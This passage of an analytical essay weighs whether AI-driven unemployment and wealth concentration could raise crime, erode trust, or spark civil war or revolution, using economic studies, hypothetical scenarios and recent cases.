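Both can be right, because a factory that automates may lower its own labour share while other businesses raise theirs. Acemoglu also points out that a lower labour share doesn't have to mean lower wages. He estimates that AI will add at most about 1.5% to national income over the next decade. If the labour share fell from 60% to 59% at the same time, workers' total income would stay almost the same and income from capital would grow by 4%. Inequality would probably rise, since rich people own most of the capital.

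None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, and neither does the recent small fall in the average American worker's buying power. Hourly pay rose by 3% in the year to November 2026, while prices rose by 3.7%.

AI's effect on wealth is easier to see. Fore reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $4.1 billion in spring 2023 to about $350 billion in January 2026, when each of its seven founders was worth an estimated $3.7 billion. Billionaires' wealth grew by 16% in 2025, to $18.3 trillion. Most measures of income don't count such gains until the owner sells shares, so the income Gini used in nearly all studies of crime and trust would barely reflect them.

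### Four possible outcomes

AI's effects on crime and trust would depend on who gains, who loses work and whether anyone replaces the lost wages. Four cases in Millbrook, where 900 households start with £20,000 and 100 with £40,000, can illustrate this.

| Case | Average income | Gini | Households that fall to £8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £22,000 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Top incomes rise to £200,000 and others stand still | £38,000 | 0.43 | 0 |
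| 450 poorer households lose work and the state replaces their income | £22,000 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 450 poorer households lose work and most of their income | £16,600 | 0.29 | 450 |
| The same, but all other incomes double | £29,600 | 0.39 | 450 |

Average income can be as misleading as the Gini. In the last case, average income rises by a third while nearly half of the households lose most of their income.

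If top incomes soar while others stand still, the long fall in American crime gives little reason to expect a crime wave, and Gould and Hijzen's results give little reason to expect a fall in social trust. Trust in parliaments and parties is more vulnerable, judging by the study of 22 European countries. However, Amodei is worried about a concentration of wealth far beyond anything in these data. People might not tolerate gains at the top that are much larger than those of the last forty years.

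If people lose their jobs but keep their income, theft should rise much less, judging by the research on unemployment benefits in Brazil and the United States. The Norwegian results are less encouraging, since property crime rose despite generous benefits.

The pandemic provides a rough test of this case. Millions of Americans stopped working in 2020 and the government sent them money. Property crime fell that year, as one would expect if theft depends mainly on income, but there were also fewer empty houses to burgle. Murder rose sharply, so replacing income evidently doesn't prevent every kind of disorder.

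Governments would have to act quickly and on a similar scale to keep people's incomes up. James Hutson, an AI researcher at Lindenwood University, expects widespread unemployment before about 2030 unless they do. His forecast appears in *Work Quake*, a collection of essays by Hutson, Downes and colleagues. Amodei suggests companies might one day keep paying employees who no longer produce anything of economic value.

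Benefit payments would not replace the status that comes with a job. Veilleux-Lepage cites research by Gidron and Hall, who found that people's sense of losing social standing predicted support for the radical right better than their material position did. An accountant who loses a job to AI and receives a generous benefit may commit no crimes but still vote for a party that promises to tear down the system.

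The evidence is strongest for cases where people lose both their work and their income, because nearly all the studies of robots, imports and mass layoffs found more property crime. But most of these studies looked at changes over a few years, so they are less useful for predicting what happens if the jobs never come back.

Job losses during fast growth are harder to judge, because rich countries have rarely experienced both at once. Gangl et al. estimate that growth could offset the damage that wider income gaps do to trust, but growth didn't prevent the long decline in American trust. Growth helps displaced workers only if somebody hires or supports them, and the American boom of the 1990s did little for young black men who had dropped out of school.

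Acemoglu argues that post-war growth raised wages largely because new technology also created new kinds of work. He estimates that these new tasks make up 40% to 50% of the work Americans do today. If AI creates few tasks that people do better than machines, an economy could grow quickly while many workers gain nothing. Growth would at least give the government more to redistribute.

### From robots to AI

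The research on robots may not reliably predict how much crime AI will cause. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and raised property-crime arrests by 1.2%. If AI lowered employment by 5 points, or 25 times as much, and arrests rose in proportion, they would rise by 30%.

This calculation is wrong, first because it combines figures that don't match. The 0.2 points is Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate, but the 1.2% comes from Liang and colleagues' comparison of counties, where the job losses were larger. Other estimates from the same research give very different answers.

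| Basis of the estimate | Increase in property crime or arrests if employment falls by 5 points |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo's national job losses | 30% |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo's local job losses | 15% |
| Liang and colleagues' own estimate of local job losses | 5% |
| Studies of individual men after mass layoffs | 2% to 3% |

The last row assumes that 5% of adults lose their jobs, that they were as likely as anyone else to commit property crime beforehand, and that their risk then rises by 43% to 60%, as it did in Brazil and Norway. It includes only crimes by the dismissed workers themselves, so it is probably too low. The estimates range from barely noticeable to severe, and we can't tell from them which is closest to the truth for AI.

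AI also threatens many office workers with degrees, whereas robots replaced factory workers. After layoffs in Brazil, crime among the laid-off workers rose by a similar percentage whatever their education, but even a large percentage increase adds few crimes among people who rarely commit them. If displaced office workers had started with a quarter of the average risk of committing property crime, even the 60% increase found in Norway would raise total property crime by less than 1%.

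A national shock could do more harm than a local one, because workers could not escape it by moving to another town. If thefts rose sharply, police would also solve a smaller share of them, making theft less risky. But governments are more likely to extend benefits when millions of voters lose their jobs than when one factory closes. The economists' letter of July 2026, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Economists warn of AI’s impacts on economy, jobs*, describes a possible transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and much faster, and nobody has measured how a shock like that affects crime.

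Between 2007 and 2010, the share of American adults in work fell by nearly 5 points. By the naive figure, property crime should have risen by almost 30%, but the FBI's count shows that it fell by about 10%. For the prediction to have been right, other causes would have had to reduce property crime by about 30% in those three years, and it had fallen by only about 7% in the three years before. The government extended unemployment benefits during the recession, which may have prevented some thefts, and employers later hired again. But a fall in employment of that size doesn't have to cause a crime wave.

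Property crime in the United States has fallen by about two-thirds since 1991, so even a 30% rise would leave the rate at less than half its 1991 level.

### Inequality and civil war

Turchin says that societies with many educated, jobless young people usually end up with a revolution, a civil war or both. Researchers have studied civil wars across the world for decades, and at first found little evidence that inequality causes them.

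*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Income inequality did not help predict where wars broke out, although Fearon and Laitin warned that the inequality data were poor. Poverty did help predict them. A country with $1,000 less income per person had 41% higher odds of a new civil war in any given year, so a country $3,000 richer than another had about a third of its odds. Fearon and Laitin think the main reason is that poor states are too weak to control remote areas where rebels can hide.

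Collier and Hoeffler reached a similar conclusion about inequality in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), which covers wars from 1960 to 1999. Wars were more likely where incomes were low, growth was slow and few boys attended secondary school. They argue that young men with poor prospects give up less by joining a rebellion, an explanation that resembles Becker's theory of crime. Mass unemployment caused by AI could therefore make it easier for rebels to recruit. But rich countries have strong police forces and armies, and almost all of the wars in these studies took place in much poorer countries.

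Later research showed that the national Gini may be the wrong measure. Suppose half of a country's people have an income of 10 and the other half have 30. The Gini is 0.25 whether the country's two ethnic groups have the same mix of rich and poor or one group is all poor and the other all rich. In the second case, poor people share a language, leaders and perhaps a territory, and they can see that their whole group is behind.

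*Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of wealth in each area. In very unequal countries, groups much poorer or much richer than average fought more often than groups near the average. A poor group may want a fairer share, and a rich one may want to stop paying for everybody else. Such comparisons can't fully separate the effect of wealth from the effects of a group's history or its exclusion from power, but they explain how inequality could matter for civil war even though the Gini coefficient doesn't predict it.

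Displaced accountants and programmers would not form a group of this kind, because they live in many places and have little in common apart from their work. The risk would be higher in a country where AI wiped out the main industry of one region, especially if the people there already thought of themselves as a separate nation.

### Revolutions and attacks

Acemoglu's claim that revolutions have followed wherever 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find work is too strong. In Greece and Spain in 2012 and 2013, more than half of the people under 25 who wanted a job had none, and many of them had degrees. There were huge protests and new radical parties in both countries, and riots in Athens, but neither country had a revolution. Family support and free elections may have helped prevent one. The crisis also eventually eased, so permanent unemployment could have a different effect.

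Turchin's argument also has weaknesses. He points out that the number of American lawyers rose from 1.5 per 1,000 people in 1970 to 4 in 2010, and cites an estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. Frustrated lawyers have certainly led revolutions, but Mounk objects in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* that Turchin never makes clear who counts as a would-be member of the elite. Turchin's periods of instability, from the 1850s to the 1910s and from the 1970s until now, are also so long that it is hard to see what would prove him wrong. In reply to a reader, Turchin agreed that the number of Americans at the most rebellious ages is now falling, although he thinks other causes matter more.

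Violence against the AI industry has already begun, on a small scale. In April 2026 a 20-year-old allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Four days earlier, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Veilleux-Lepage, who describes both cases, argues that AI creates conditions that have led to political violence in the past. People who lose jobs or benefits cannot tell who made the decision, so they may target whoever is visible, such as an executive or a local politician.

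But neither attack is evidence that job losses lead to violence. The man accused of attacking Altman's house had written that AI would probably cause human extinction, and the Indianapolis note was about data centres. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances he describes and that fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He therefore calls grievance necessary but not sufficient for such violence, and doesn't predict when or how often attacks will happen. Because so many people have these grievances, they are of little help in predicting who will become violent.

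*The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, makes the bolder forecast that AI is very likely to feed extremism and lead to violence in the coming years. By September 2025, however, RANE had seen only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks. More attacks seem likely if AI becomes more disruptive, but a few dozen a year would be terrorism rather than a general breakdown of order.

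Wider unrest may depend on whom people blame. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that politicians' ability to exploit the issue will depend on who the public thinks wins and loses from AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that the real backlash will come if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people widely blame AI. That is a hypothesis, and the rise in unemployment can't be enough by itself. American unemployment rose by about five points between 2007 and 2009, when people mostly blamed banks and the government. This led to the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street, protest movements that changed American politics without a lasting rise in violence.
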